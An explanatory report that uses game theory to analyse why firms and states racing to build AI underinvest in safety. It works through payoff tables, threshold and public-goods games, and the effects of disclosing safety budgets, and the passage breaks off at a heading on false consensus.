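# Information disclosure and underinvestment in safety in competitive technology races

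## Why do competitors in a race invest too little in safety, and what could be published about it?

A technology race is a competition to develop a technology, with the largest reward going to whoever develops it first. If the technology is dangerous, each competitor must also choose its safety investment, which is the money, staff, computing power or time it spends on making its technology less risky, even though this slows it down. Firms and states in such races tend to invest less in safety than they would jointly prefer. Publishing what they invest, perhaps only as an industry total or average, might change that, depending largely on why they invest too little.

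Economists have modelled races since the patent-race papers of the late 1970s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now the main case. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists models of AI races from a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to a 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, and calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. People close to the industry describe the same pressure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. They add that governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under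 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. These informed judgements do not measure how much the pressure reduces safety investment.

### Why caution costs a firm more than it returns

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early account of this problem for AI companies, at a time when few rules aimed specifically at AI existed. Askell and colleagues pointed out that making a system safer takes more data work, testing and research, and rules out some lucrative products. It also takes time, which matters if being first is valuable. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, hire scarce specialists before others do, and win customers who later find it hard to switch. These advantages are not certain, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The paper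 acknowledged evidence that entering late is often better. Where that is true, speed is worth less and conflicts less with safety.

Most of the benefits of caution go to other people. Suppose a testing programme costs a firm $5 million and reduces the expected damage from accidents by $20 million, a net gain to society of $15 million. If the firm would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the programme saves it just $2 million, so a profit-seeking firm skips it. Economists call the remaining nine-tenths an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to produce many such costs, because its harms can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and because it remains unclear who is legally liable for them. Even under strict liability, a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company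 or insurer could pay for.

A monopolist would underinvest for this reason too, but competition adds another. When one firm cuts safety to go faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut as well. Once every firm has cut, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they are all building more dangerous systems. A race can therefore push safety investment below both the level that is best for society and the level the competitors would choose if they could all choose together.

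A race to market need not cause investment in safety to collapse. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues attribute the absence of such a collapse in that industry to regulation, liability and market forces, which make a firm pay for more of the harm it causes. Competition can even raise safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, and finds that those businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In the model, accidents raise a business's own costs, so a safer business can take customers from its rivals. The provider may still underinvest because it does not collect the full value of the safety it supplies. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, but not catastrophes, where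 the firm that causes the harm may bear only a small part of it.

### Two firms and two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the competitive part of the problem precise. In this example, two firms, A and B, decide at the same time whether to invest in safety or cut it. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

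| | B invests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the other firm to do. If A expects B to invest, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by investing. If A expects B to cut, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by investing. Cutting is therefore A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. Both firms cut and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both invested. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The table's only equilibrium is for both firms to cut. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

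Now suppose that a firm gets 2 instead of 4 when it cuts safety and its rival invests, perhaps because it would lose more in a disaster or because customers would leave. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B invests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm now does best to invest if its rival invests, but still does best to cut if its rival cuts. There are two equilibria, one where both firms invest and one where both cut, and both firms prefer the first. This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

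A's beliefs about B affect A's best choice only in the second table, the coordination game. Write *p* for the probability that A gives to B investing. In the coordination game, investing is worth 3*p* to A on average and cutting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so investing is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, investing is again worth 3*p*, but cutting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is one point more at every value of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes more generally that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, then, even accurate news about the rival gives a firm no reason to act differently.

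Theorists disagree about which payoff table fits AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma, because the risks of war and loss of control are so great that a state would hold back if it were confident its rival would too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states see the harm from catastrophe as small relative to the benefit of winning safely, the only equilibrium is a race, especially when the two are nearly level. As they see the harm as greater, the game can become a trust dilemma, and if the perceived harm is great enough,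 both states pause whatever they expect of each other. Both papers concern governments choosing whether to build a technology at all. Their classifications may not apply to firms, which choose what share of their budget to spend on safety and have less to lose from coming second.

### Payoffs or beliefs

The two tables illustrate two causes of underinvestment. In the first, the cause is the payoffs. Each firm knows what the other will do and does what is best for itself, but the result is bad for both. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, a liability rule or a binding agreement, would change that result, even if both firms had perfect information. In the second table, the cause can be mistaken beliefs. Two firms that would each gladly invest if the other did may both cut safety because each wrongly expects the other to. Accurate information could correct that mistake.

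Askell and colleagues allowed for both causes in a footnote. An older definition of a collective action problem required each party to gain by defecting "regardless of what others do". They replaced those words with "given what we expect others will do", so the definition covers the coordination game as well as the prisoner's dilemma. They then separated trust, the probability *p*, from four features of the payoffs: the gain from mutual cooperation, the loss from cooperating alone, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and the loss when everyone defects. In another footnote, they noted that where mistaken beliefs about the value of cooperating cause the problem, correcting them can solve it. They argued about what could happen, but offered no evidence on how often AI companies misjudge one another, and called it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem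 at all.

A firm's pessimism about its rivals can be accurate. In the coordination game, if each firm expects the other to cut safety and both do, a published figure would only confirm what they believed. Publishing information can correct beliefs when firms intend to invest in safety, or already do, and their rivals do not know it.

Firms can also be wrong about the danger itself. A firm that thinks its technology is harmless will invest little in safety whatever it believes about its competitors, so it needs evidence about accidents. Outsiders can easily confuse this error with a mistaken belief about competitors, since both look like carelessness. Carelessness does not always indicate an error, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes its participants' unsafe choices not only to their attitude to risk but also to the race,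 which changed what taking a risk was worth to them.

Publishing figures on safety investment can change competitors' payoffs as well as their beliefs, because customers, investors or regulators who see the figures may punish the firm that invests least. Competitors who meet repeatedly can also punish each other, and a firm that expects retaliation next year gains less by cutting safety investment this year. Askell and colleagues note that this can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

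### Safety as a public good

The usual model for more than two competitors is a public goods game, in which each player can give something up to produce a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose each of five firms can put 10 into a common pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five, including any that contributed nothing. A firm that contributes 10 gets back only 6 from its own contribution, so it loses 4 by contributing, however many of the others contribute. But if all five contribute, each ends up 20 ahead. This game is linear, meaning that the shared benefit rises in proportion to contributions. It is a prisoner's dilemma for many players, and each firm's best response is to contribute nothing, even if it learns how many others contribute.

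In a non-linear public goods game, the benefit does not rise in proportion to contributions. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) build one in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* by letting the multiplier depend on the number of contributors. Their general formula covers the case where the multiplier equals that number. In that case, a lone contributor among the five firms gets back 2 of the 10 it puts in. A firm that joins four others raises its share of the pool from 32 to 50, a gain of 18 for a cost of 10. A firm gains by contributing if at least three of the other four contribute, breaks even if two do, and loses if fewer do. Returns that grow this way can produce a coordination game with two equilibria, one where everyone contributes and one where no one does.

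Diminishing returns can have the opposite effect. If the first contributions bring most of the benefit, contributing is worthwhile only while few others do it. A firm that discovers its rivals are investing heavily in safety then has a reason to invest less. Hauert and McAvoy treat threshold games, where the benefit appears only above a minimum number of contributors, as a further special case.

Safety could plausibly take either form. If one careless firm can cause a disaster for everyone, a firm's own caution does little good until nearly all the others are careful too. If firms share their safety research, the first results may be much more useful than the tenth, and a firm can wait for others to produce them. Hauert and McAvoy study the evolution of cooperation, so their mathematics shows what each form would imply but not which one describes a given industry.

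### What competitors could disclose

Competitors could publish several facts about themselves, with different effects on a race. One is capability, which means how far a competitor's technology has advanced or its capacity to advance it. Test scores and computing power are examples. Rivals learn from them mainly who is likely to win, which can make a race more dangerous. Competitors could also publish their safety investment, which is separate from capability and bears most directly on *p*. A competitor can also announce a decision to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. A company that announced such a slowdown would reveal a choice about speed but not how much it spends on safety.

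Most current safety disclosure describes companies' plans. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which sets out how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. California now has a law on the transparency of such frameworks and on incident reporting, and the European Union has its own transparency rules for general-purpose AI. A rival can read a company's framework without learning how many people or how much computing power the company has assigned to carrying it out. Developers also keep private much of what they know about safety problems during development.

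Figures can be published with each competitor's name attached (named disclosure) or as a total, average or distribution that doesn't show who reported what (aggregate disclosure). With only two firms, a total still reveals each firm's figure to the other, which can subtract its own. With ten, an average hides individual figures, but it can also hide whether all ten invest moderately or two invest a great deal and the rest almost nothing. Customers and regulators need named figures to reward a particular firm, but an average may be enough to correct a general misjudgement of the industry.

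A published figure can influence a firm's choice only if it appears before the firm chooses. In the two tables, the firms move simultaneously, so each has to guess what its rivals will do. If a firm announces its safety budget beforehand, rivals can use that figure instead of guessing, provided they believe the firm will keep to it. A report issued afterwards is easier to check but comes too late to affect the round it describes. It can still influence the next round if firms set their safety budgets each year and use last year's figures as a forecast.

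## When does learning what rivals invest change a firm's own choice?

A firm that learns, before it sets its safety budget, that it has misjudged how much its rivals invest in safety may invest more, invest less or change nothing. Its response depends partly on whether it had underestimated or overestimated their investment, and partly on whether safety investments are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. They are complements if more investment by rivals makes a firm want to invest more, as in the coordination game, and substitutes if it makes the firm want to invest less, as when the first few contributions bring most of the benefit.

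| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm had guessed too low** | It invests more | It invests less |
| **Firm had guessed too high** | It invests less | It invests more |

The rule follows from the firm's best response, *b*(*e*), which is the amount it invests when it expects its average rival to invest *e*. If the true figure is *t*, learning it changes the firm's investment by *b*(*t*) − *b*(*e*). For small errors, this is roughly the slope of *b* multiplied by the error, *t* − *e*. Suppose a firm adds 50 cents for every extra dollar it expects from its average rival. If it expected $10 million and learns the figure is $16 million, it adds $3 million. If it expected $20 million, it cuts $2 million. With a slope of minus one half, it would cut $3 million in the first case and add $2 million in the second. Accurate news therefore lowers safety investment in two of the table's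 four cells. If some firms guess too low and others too high, publishing the average moves their budgets in opposite directions.

If cutting safety is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game, the slope of its best response is zero, and the size of its error about rivals' investment makes no difference. If a regulator published every firm's safety budget, no firm would change its own unless publication also changed the payoffs.

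When a firm chooses only whether to invest, news about its rival can also leave its choice unchanged. In the coordination game, a firm invests if *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival investing, is above one half. Correcting *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore doesn't affect its decision, but a smaller correction from 0.45 to 0.55 leads it to invest.

### Five firms and a threshold of three

Within the same industry, firms' investments can be complements at one level of belief about what rivals will invest and substitutes at another. Suppose five firms could each pay 1 to join a shared system for reporting accidents, which works only if at least three join. This minimum number of contributors is called the provision threshold. If the system works, every firm gains 4, including those that paid nothing.

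A firm's payment makes a difference only if exactly two of its four rivals also pay. The firm is then pivotal, meaning that its own choice decides whether the system works. If each rival pays independently with probability *p*, there are six ways to pick the two that pay, so the probability of being pivotal is

6*p*²(1 − *p*)².

Paying is worthwhile if 4 times this probability exceeds the cost of 1, so the probability must exceed 0.25. This is true for *p* between about 0.29 and 0.71.

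| Belief about each rival, *p* | Probability of being pivotal | Expected gain from paying, after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.39 |

A firm that believed rivals' investment was 0.2 and learns that it is 0.5 starts to invest, because the threshold now seems within reach. A firm that believed it was 0.5 and learns that it is 0.8 stops investing, because the others will probably reach the threshold without it. Both firms had guessed too low. A correction from 0.2 to 0.8 does not change a firm's choice. Before the news, it does not invest because it expects the threshold to be missed, and afterward it still does not invest because it expects to benefit without contributing.

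The threshold determines whether news that rivals are more likely to invest mainly encourages a firm to invest or discourages it. If all five firms must invest, a firm is pivotal with probability *p*⁴, where *p* is each rival's probability of investing. The firm invests when *p* is above 0.71, so such news can only encourage it. If one firm is enough, the probability of being pivotal is (1 − *p*)⁴ and the firm invests when *p* is below 0.29, so the same news can only discourage it.

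Learning how many rivals have already committed can change a firm's choice even when learning the rate at which they invest cannot. If the benefit were 2.5 instead of 4, no value of *p* would justify investing, because the probability of being pivotal never exceeds 0.375 and 2.5 × 0.375 is less than 1. Yet a firm that knew exactly two rivals had signed binding contracts would gain 1.5 by joining them. An industry average of past behaviour does not tell a firm how many rivals have committed.

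These calculations also assume that only one firm sees the report. If all five firms believed the rate was 0.2 and then read a report putting it at 0.5, all five would pay, two more than the system needs. If each then expected this year's rate of 100 per cent to continue next year, none would pay. The next report would show a rate of zero, which would give no firm a reason to start paying again. Firms that anticipate one another's reactions would avoid this mistake, but they would have to predict both what the report contains and how the others read it.

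### Does one firm's restraint slow the others?

In a race, a firm can also infer from a rival's safety budget how fast the rival is moving. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too.

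A much simpler race, which leaves out the cost of arriving later, shows how both results can arise. Let firms A and B have equal resources, and let *a* and *b* be the shares they spend on speed, with the rest going to safety. A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The winner's system causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the winner's own share on speed. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1, whoever causes it. A's expected payoff is

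(*a* − 2*a*² − *b*²)/(*a* + *b*).

If one firm spends 20 per cent on speed, its rival's best response is also to spend 20 per cent, so this is the equilibrium for two firms. The same calculation gives these results for larger numbers of identical firms.

| Number of firms | Share each spends on speed | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |

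A firm's own caution protects it only if it wins the race, and each additional rival makes winning less likely. A catastrophe caused by a rival harms the firm however cautious it was. As the number of firms grows, each firm therefore gains less from investing in safety and more from speed, because speed takes the prize from more rivals.

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody raced. But a single firm that dropped out would have an expected payoff of −0.27, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still be exposed to the risk from the other three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A firm in that position may race even if it fully understands the danger.

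If B commits to spending only 10 per cent on speed, and A sees this before choosing, A's best response falls from 20 to 15.5 per cent. Losing to B is now less dangerous for A, and A has a good chance of winning at a lower speed, so it gains more from making its own system safe. Safety investments are therefore complements here. The risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 per cent, A's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.38, and B's rises slightly, to 0.22. Even if B's spending had not changed, an accurate figure for it would have slowed A if A had overestimated B's speed, and made A faster if A had underestimated it.

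In this example, A can infer B's speed from B's safety budget only because A knows B's total resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. A firm whose budget has grown can therefore spend more on safety and still move faster, so publishing its safety spending in dollars without its total budget could hide the acceleration.

### Races with weaker or opposite responses

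In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a model of three AI companies, rivals slow down somewhat when one company does. The model is calibrated to an assumed 75 per cent risk of catastrophe when all three race. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. When one company cuts its share from 50 per cent to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if a rule held all three to the same low share. Safety spending is fixed in this comparison, so the rivals are responding to news about speed.

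Whether a company responds to a rival's slowdown by slowing down or speeding up depends on the payoffs. The slowdown improves the company's chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down too. But if its chance of winning moves closer to 50%, it also gains more from each extra month of lead, which is a reason to speed up. Near an equal race among *N* companies, the reason to slow down prevails only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company has at stake without it. With two companies, this condition is always met. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the other stake, and with five, more than 15 times. The calibrated case has three companies and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one produces no response from the others.

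In other models, learning that rivals are holding back has even less scope to change a firm's choice. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even a larger catastrophe deters no one. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an activity that endangers them all if it passes an unknown limit. Adding players beyond the first two makes the race less reckless, the opposite of what he later found with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity can be an equilibrium, so an industry average could look reassuring while hiding the one competitor that matters.

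These models make different assumptions about the effects of speed and who bears the harm, and none of their payoffs are estimated from firms' observed behaviour. They show that a credible safety commitment can slow rivals, but how often it would do so among real AI companies is unknown.

### Launching now or testing for longer

A firm can also invest in safety by delaying its launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from Toulouse, studies two firms that can launch an AI product immediately or spend a period testing it. A firm that launches immediately risks liability if its product proves unsafe, but if the product is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later.

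Suppose there is a 55 per cent chance that the product is unsafe, and that a firm alone in the market earns 1 from a safe product or loses 1 from an unsafe one. The two firms' products have the same faults, testing finds every fault, and both periods count equally. A firm that launches alone then loses 0.10 on average in the first period. If both firms launch, they split the market and each loses 0.05 on average. But an early launcher gains 0.45 × (*k* − ½) from its head start, where *k* is the market share it keeps after the rival arrives.

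| Share an early launcher keeps, *k* | Net gain from launching early if the rival waits | Net gain if the rival launches early | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.035 | +0.085 | Launch early either way |
| 67% | −0.025 | +0.025 | Do what the rival does |
| 55% | −0.078 | −0.028 | Wait either way |

News about the rival's plans matters only when *k* is 67 per cent. A firm then launches early if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. Both firms could wait or both could launch early, and each would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call the joint launch a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If each firm wrongly expects the other to launch early, the two could avoid this race by disclosing their testing schedules, provided each believed the other would keep to its schedule. With *k* at 80 per cent, the same disclosure would not change either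 firm's choice.

The effect of a rival's testing plans can reverse if testing is unreliable and the products are very similar. A firm can then learn from the rival's launch whether its own product is safe, so it may prefer to wait while the rival takes the risk. For some levels of risk, only one of the two firms launches early. At these levels, longer testing by one firm is a substitute for longer testing by the other, because a firm that learns its rival plans a long test can't expect to learn from an early launch and has more reason to launch its own product.

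Choi and colleagues assume that a launch publicly reveals whether a product is safe, while test results stay private. They do not model disclosure of safety budgets. In their model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their result fits ordinary product failures better than irreversible ones. Still, it shows that the same information about a rival's caution can make a firm more or less cautious, depending on how much the firm can learn without launching.

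### When a published figure works as a commitment

A firm that makes a commitment restrains itself to influence rivals who have yet to choose, whereas a firm that only corrects a mistaken belief does not change its own conduct. In the simple race between A and B, B gained by cutting its speed share to 10 per cent because A saw the cut in time to respond. If A had learned of the cut only after choosing, A would have stayed at 20 per cent and B's payoff would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.13. B would have anticipated this and would not have slowed down.

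Announcing a budget first commits B only if B cannot easily reverse it. Once A has settled on 15.5 per cent, B's best response is to raise its own share from 10 to about 18 per cent. If B can do so, A has little reason to believe the original announcement. The budget is hard to reverse if, for instance, B has already spent the money or signed long contracts for computing power that only its safety staff may use.

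Investment figures that arrive after a firm has made a choice can still affect its later choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace together when capabilities are hidden.

### What if rivals see the figure imperfectly?

Published safety figures will contain errors, and a result in game theory suggests that even small errors could destroy the value of a commitment. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that the first mover loses its advantage if the second mover observes the first move with even slight noise. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose between two actions, S and C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

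| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two firms choose simultaneously, the leader always does better with C, so the follower also chooses C and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly before choosing, the leader can choose S, the follower will also choose S, and the leader gets 5.

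Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is correct 99 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose S, it treats any report of C as a mistake and chooses S regardless. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6, so the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where both choose C. By the same argument, rivals who are certain a firm will cut corners on safety would dismiss a report of high safety investment as an error, and the firm would gain nothing by investing more.

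Bagwell's conclusion depends on that certainty. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, proved that when the noise is small, his game always has another equilibrium, in which players choose some actions at random and the outcome is close to the one under perfect observation. If the report is 99 per cent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium chooses S with probability 0.99 and has an expected payoff of about 4.99. Because the leader occasionally chooses C, the follower has a reason to act on the report. Turocy's computations show that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as accuracy is at least 75 per cent. That cut-off is specific to these payoffs and does not apply to safety reporting in general.

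Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that in practice followers are rarely certain what the leader will do. They may doubt the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and any such doubt gives them a reason to look at what the leader did. This argument readily applies to technology companies, which can hardly be sure of their rivals' safety budgets in advance. In a separate example, the follower observes the leader's choice only some of the time, and the leader commits with certainty only if the chance of being observed is at least three quarters. A safety commitment may likewise have little effect if few rivals read the report that discloses it, even if the report is accurate.

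The result partly extends to larger groups and to contests. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with many players, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives when observation is slightly noisy, except under exceptional payoff structures. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests, which are closer to races, and let the second mover pay for a more precise signal. He found an equilibrium with some randomness that preserves the full value of commitment.

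Players may not reach a favourable equilibrium even when one exists. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several processes by which players might learn or imitate one another. Only one always led to the commitment outcome under noise, and in typical cases the players ended up without commitment even as the noise shrank towards zero. However, the laboratory experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. This result counts against the claim that any noise ruins commitment, but the experiment used a small game with known payoffs, so it does not show how much error competing firms would tolerate.

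Aggregate disclosure makes an individual commitment harder to see. If one of ten equally large firms shifts 10 per cent of its resources from speed to safety, the average share devoted to safety across the industry rises by only one percentage point. Rivals might attribute such a small change to reporting errors or to another firm's decision. A firm that wants its restraint to slow its rivals therefore has a reason to publish its figure under its name.

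## How do false uniqueness and false consensus block cooperation?

One firm's mistake about its rivals affects mainly its own budget, but if every firm is mistaken, the whole industry can get stuck. *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks and suggest new mechanisms to prompt cooperation* (Santos, Levin and Vasconcelos, 2021) models mathematically how this could happen. The paper is motivated mainly by climate action, and its model includes no disclosure. Players misjudge how many others contribute. If contributors and non-contributors err in opposite directions, the population can end up in a deadlock, in which contribution stays low or partial although everyone would be better off if all contributed.

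### A threshold game with one tipping point

Players from a large population meet in random groups of *N*. Each player either contributes, at a cost *c*, or does not. If the number of contributors reaches the provision threshold *M*, every group member receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*, plus a share of the contributions multiplied by *f*. Otherwise, contributors lose *c* and get nothing back. In a technology race, a contributor would be a firm that invests in safety, and *M* would be the number of such firms an industry needs before some common safeguard works.

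The main results on deadlocks use groups of 11, a threshold of 8, a benefit of 10, a cost of 1 and an enhancement *f* of 1.5. Because *f* is above 1, the game is a coordination game with equilibria at full and zero contribution, and a player still gains by contributing after the group has passed the threshold. The five-firm reporting system in the previous section had no such reward, so a firm that expected enough others to pay would stop paying.

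A simple payoff rule with these parameters gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose that eight contributors bring every member of the group 10, and that each further contribution brings every member another 1.5. A player's contribution earns 10 if exactly seven of the ten others contribute, 1.5 if eight or more do, and nothing otherwise. After the cost, the expected gain from contributing is therefore

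10 × P(exactly 7) + 1.5 × P(8 or more) − 1.

| Share of the population a player believes contributes | Chance that exactly 7 of 10 others contribute | Chance that 8 or more do | Expected gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.2% | −0.91 |
| 40% | 4.2% | 1.2% | −0.56 |
| 50% | 11.7% | 5.5% | +0.25 |
| 70% | 26.7% | 38.3% | +2.24 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | +0.50 |

The gain turns positive when about 47 per cent of players contribute. If players know the true share, contributing spreads above this tipping point and dies out below it. A lower provision threshold makes coordination easier. With a threshold of five, the same rule puts the tipping point at about 21 per cent. All these percentages illustrate the mechanism and may not match the curves that Santos and colleagues plot.

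Players in the model reconsider their choice from time to time and move towards the best response to what they think the others are doing, rather than calculating an equilibrium in advance. Any error in their estimate of the others' behaviour therefore directly affects what they do next.

### Two errors and four biases

In the model, contributors misjudge the share of contributors by χ, and non-contributors misjudge it by δ. A negative value means an underestimate. The signs of χ and δ combine to give four biases. The table shows each bias for a population in which half the players contribute, every error is 20 percentage points in size, and the tipping point is 47 per cent.

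| Bias | χ | δ | Contributors believe the share is | Non-contributors believe it is | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trust | − | − | 30% | 30% | Contributors stop, the others stay out |
| Over-trust | + | + | 70% | 70% | Contributors continue, the others join |
| False uniqueness | − | + | 30% | 70% | Contributors stop, the others join |
| False consensus | + | − | 70% | 30% | Nobody changes |

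In under-trust and over-trust, all players make the same mistake, whatever they choose themselves. In false uniqueness, they all think their own choice is rarer than it is, and in false consensus they think it is more common than it is.

### When everyone errs in the same direction

Under-trust raises the tipping point from 47 to 67 per cent if all players underestimate the share of contributors by 20 percentage points. A population with 60 per cent contributing would reach full contribution if its members saw the true share, but with under-trust, contribution falls to zero. Over-trust of the same size lowers the tipping point to 27 per cent. Players contribute because they believe the group benefit is within reach when it is not, and their contributions then bring it within reach.

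Morsky and Akçay (2021), in *False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms*, found a similar effect in a different model. Newcomers join a community believing that it is highly cooperative, and some contribute for that reason. Later they learn the true level, and those who are disappointed may leave. High cooperation can outlast the false belief that started it. One of their examples is Morpheus, a file-sharing program that displayed its total numbers of users and files. These totals suggested that the typical user shared a great deal, when most shared relatively little. An industry total for safety investment could mislead in the same way. But firms cannot leave their industry as easily as users can leave a file-sharing network, so the model may not apply to them.

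Over-trust helps only if players still want to contribute once their group is sure to reach the threshold. Santos and colleagues also examined an enhancement of 0.8, at which a player loses by contributing to a group that already has enough contributors. Over-trusting players may then hold back because they wrongly believe that their group has enough. Under the simple rule with this enhancement, accurately informed players stop joining when about 93 per cent contribute, and more than 99 per cent of groups reach the threshold. If everyone overestimates the share of contributors by 20 percentage points, they stop joining at 73 per cent, and only about two-thirds of groups succeed. An industry whose companies overestimate each other's caution could therefore be more dangerous than one whose companies judge it accurately.

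### False uniqueness keeps everyone switching

Under false uniqueness, a contributor who underestimates the share of contributors by 20 percentage points continues only if the true share is above 67 per cent. A non-contributor who overestimates it by 20 points joins whenever the true share is above 27 per cent. Between those two figures, contributors want to stop because they think the group will miss the threshold and their money will be wasted, while non-contributors want to start because they think the threshold is safely within reach and that they should get the extra return.

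If contributors and non-contributors reconsider equally often, the population settles at 50 per cent contributing, because more players stop than start when the share is above half, and more start than stop when it is below. Santos and colleagues plot this as a gradient of selection, which measures how much more likely the number of contributors is to rise than to fall. With no bias, the gradient changes sign once, at the tipping point. With false uniqueness, it also changes sign at a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors, and the population has to pass a second, higher tipping point to reach full contribution.

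When half the population contributes, only 11 per cent of random groups of 11 contain the eight contributors they need. Under the simple payoff rule, players earn about 0.7 each on average, compared with 13.5 if everyone contributed. Santos and colleagues call this mixture the worst case from a social point of view because players make contributions that fall short of the threshold. That is true of the groups that fail, but in this example the successful groups gain enough to leave the population slightly better off on average than if nobody contributed.

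The mixture is stable only for the population as a whole, since individual players keep changing their choice. In an industry, average safety investment would stay roughly constant while individual firms repeatedly raised and cut their budgets. Budgets can change for many other reasons, so this pattern alone would not prove that firms suffer from false uniqueness.

The constant switching also depends on the model's odd assumption that a firm's error is determined by its current choice. A firm that stops investing immediately goes from underestimating its rivals' investment to overestimating it. If each firm kept its own error instead, the investing firms that underestimate others' investment would stop, the non-investing firms that overestimate it would start, and neither group would then have reason to switch again. The firms now investing would overestimate how many others invest, and those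 not investing would underestimate it, so a single round of switching would have turned false uniqueness into false consensus.

### False consensus keeps everyone where they are

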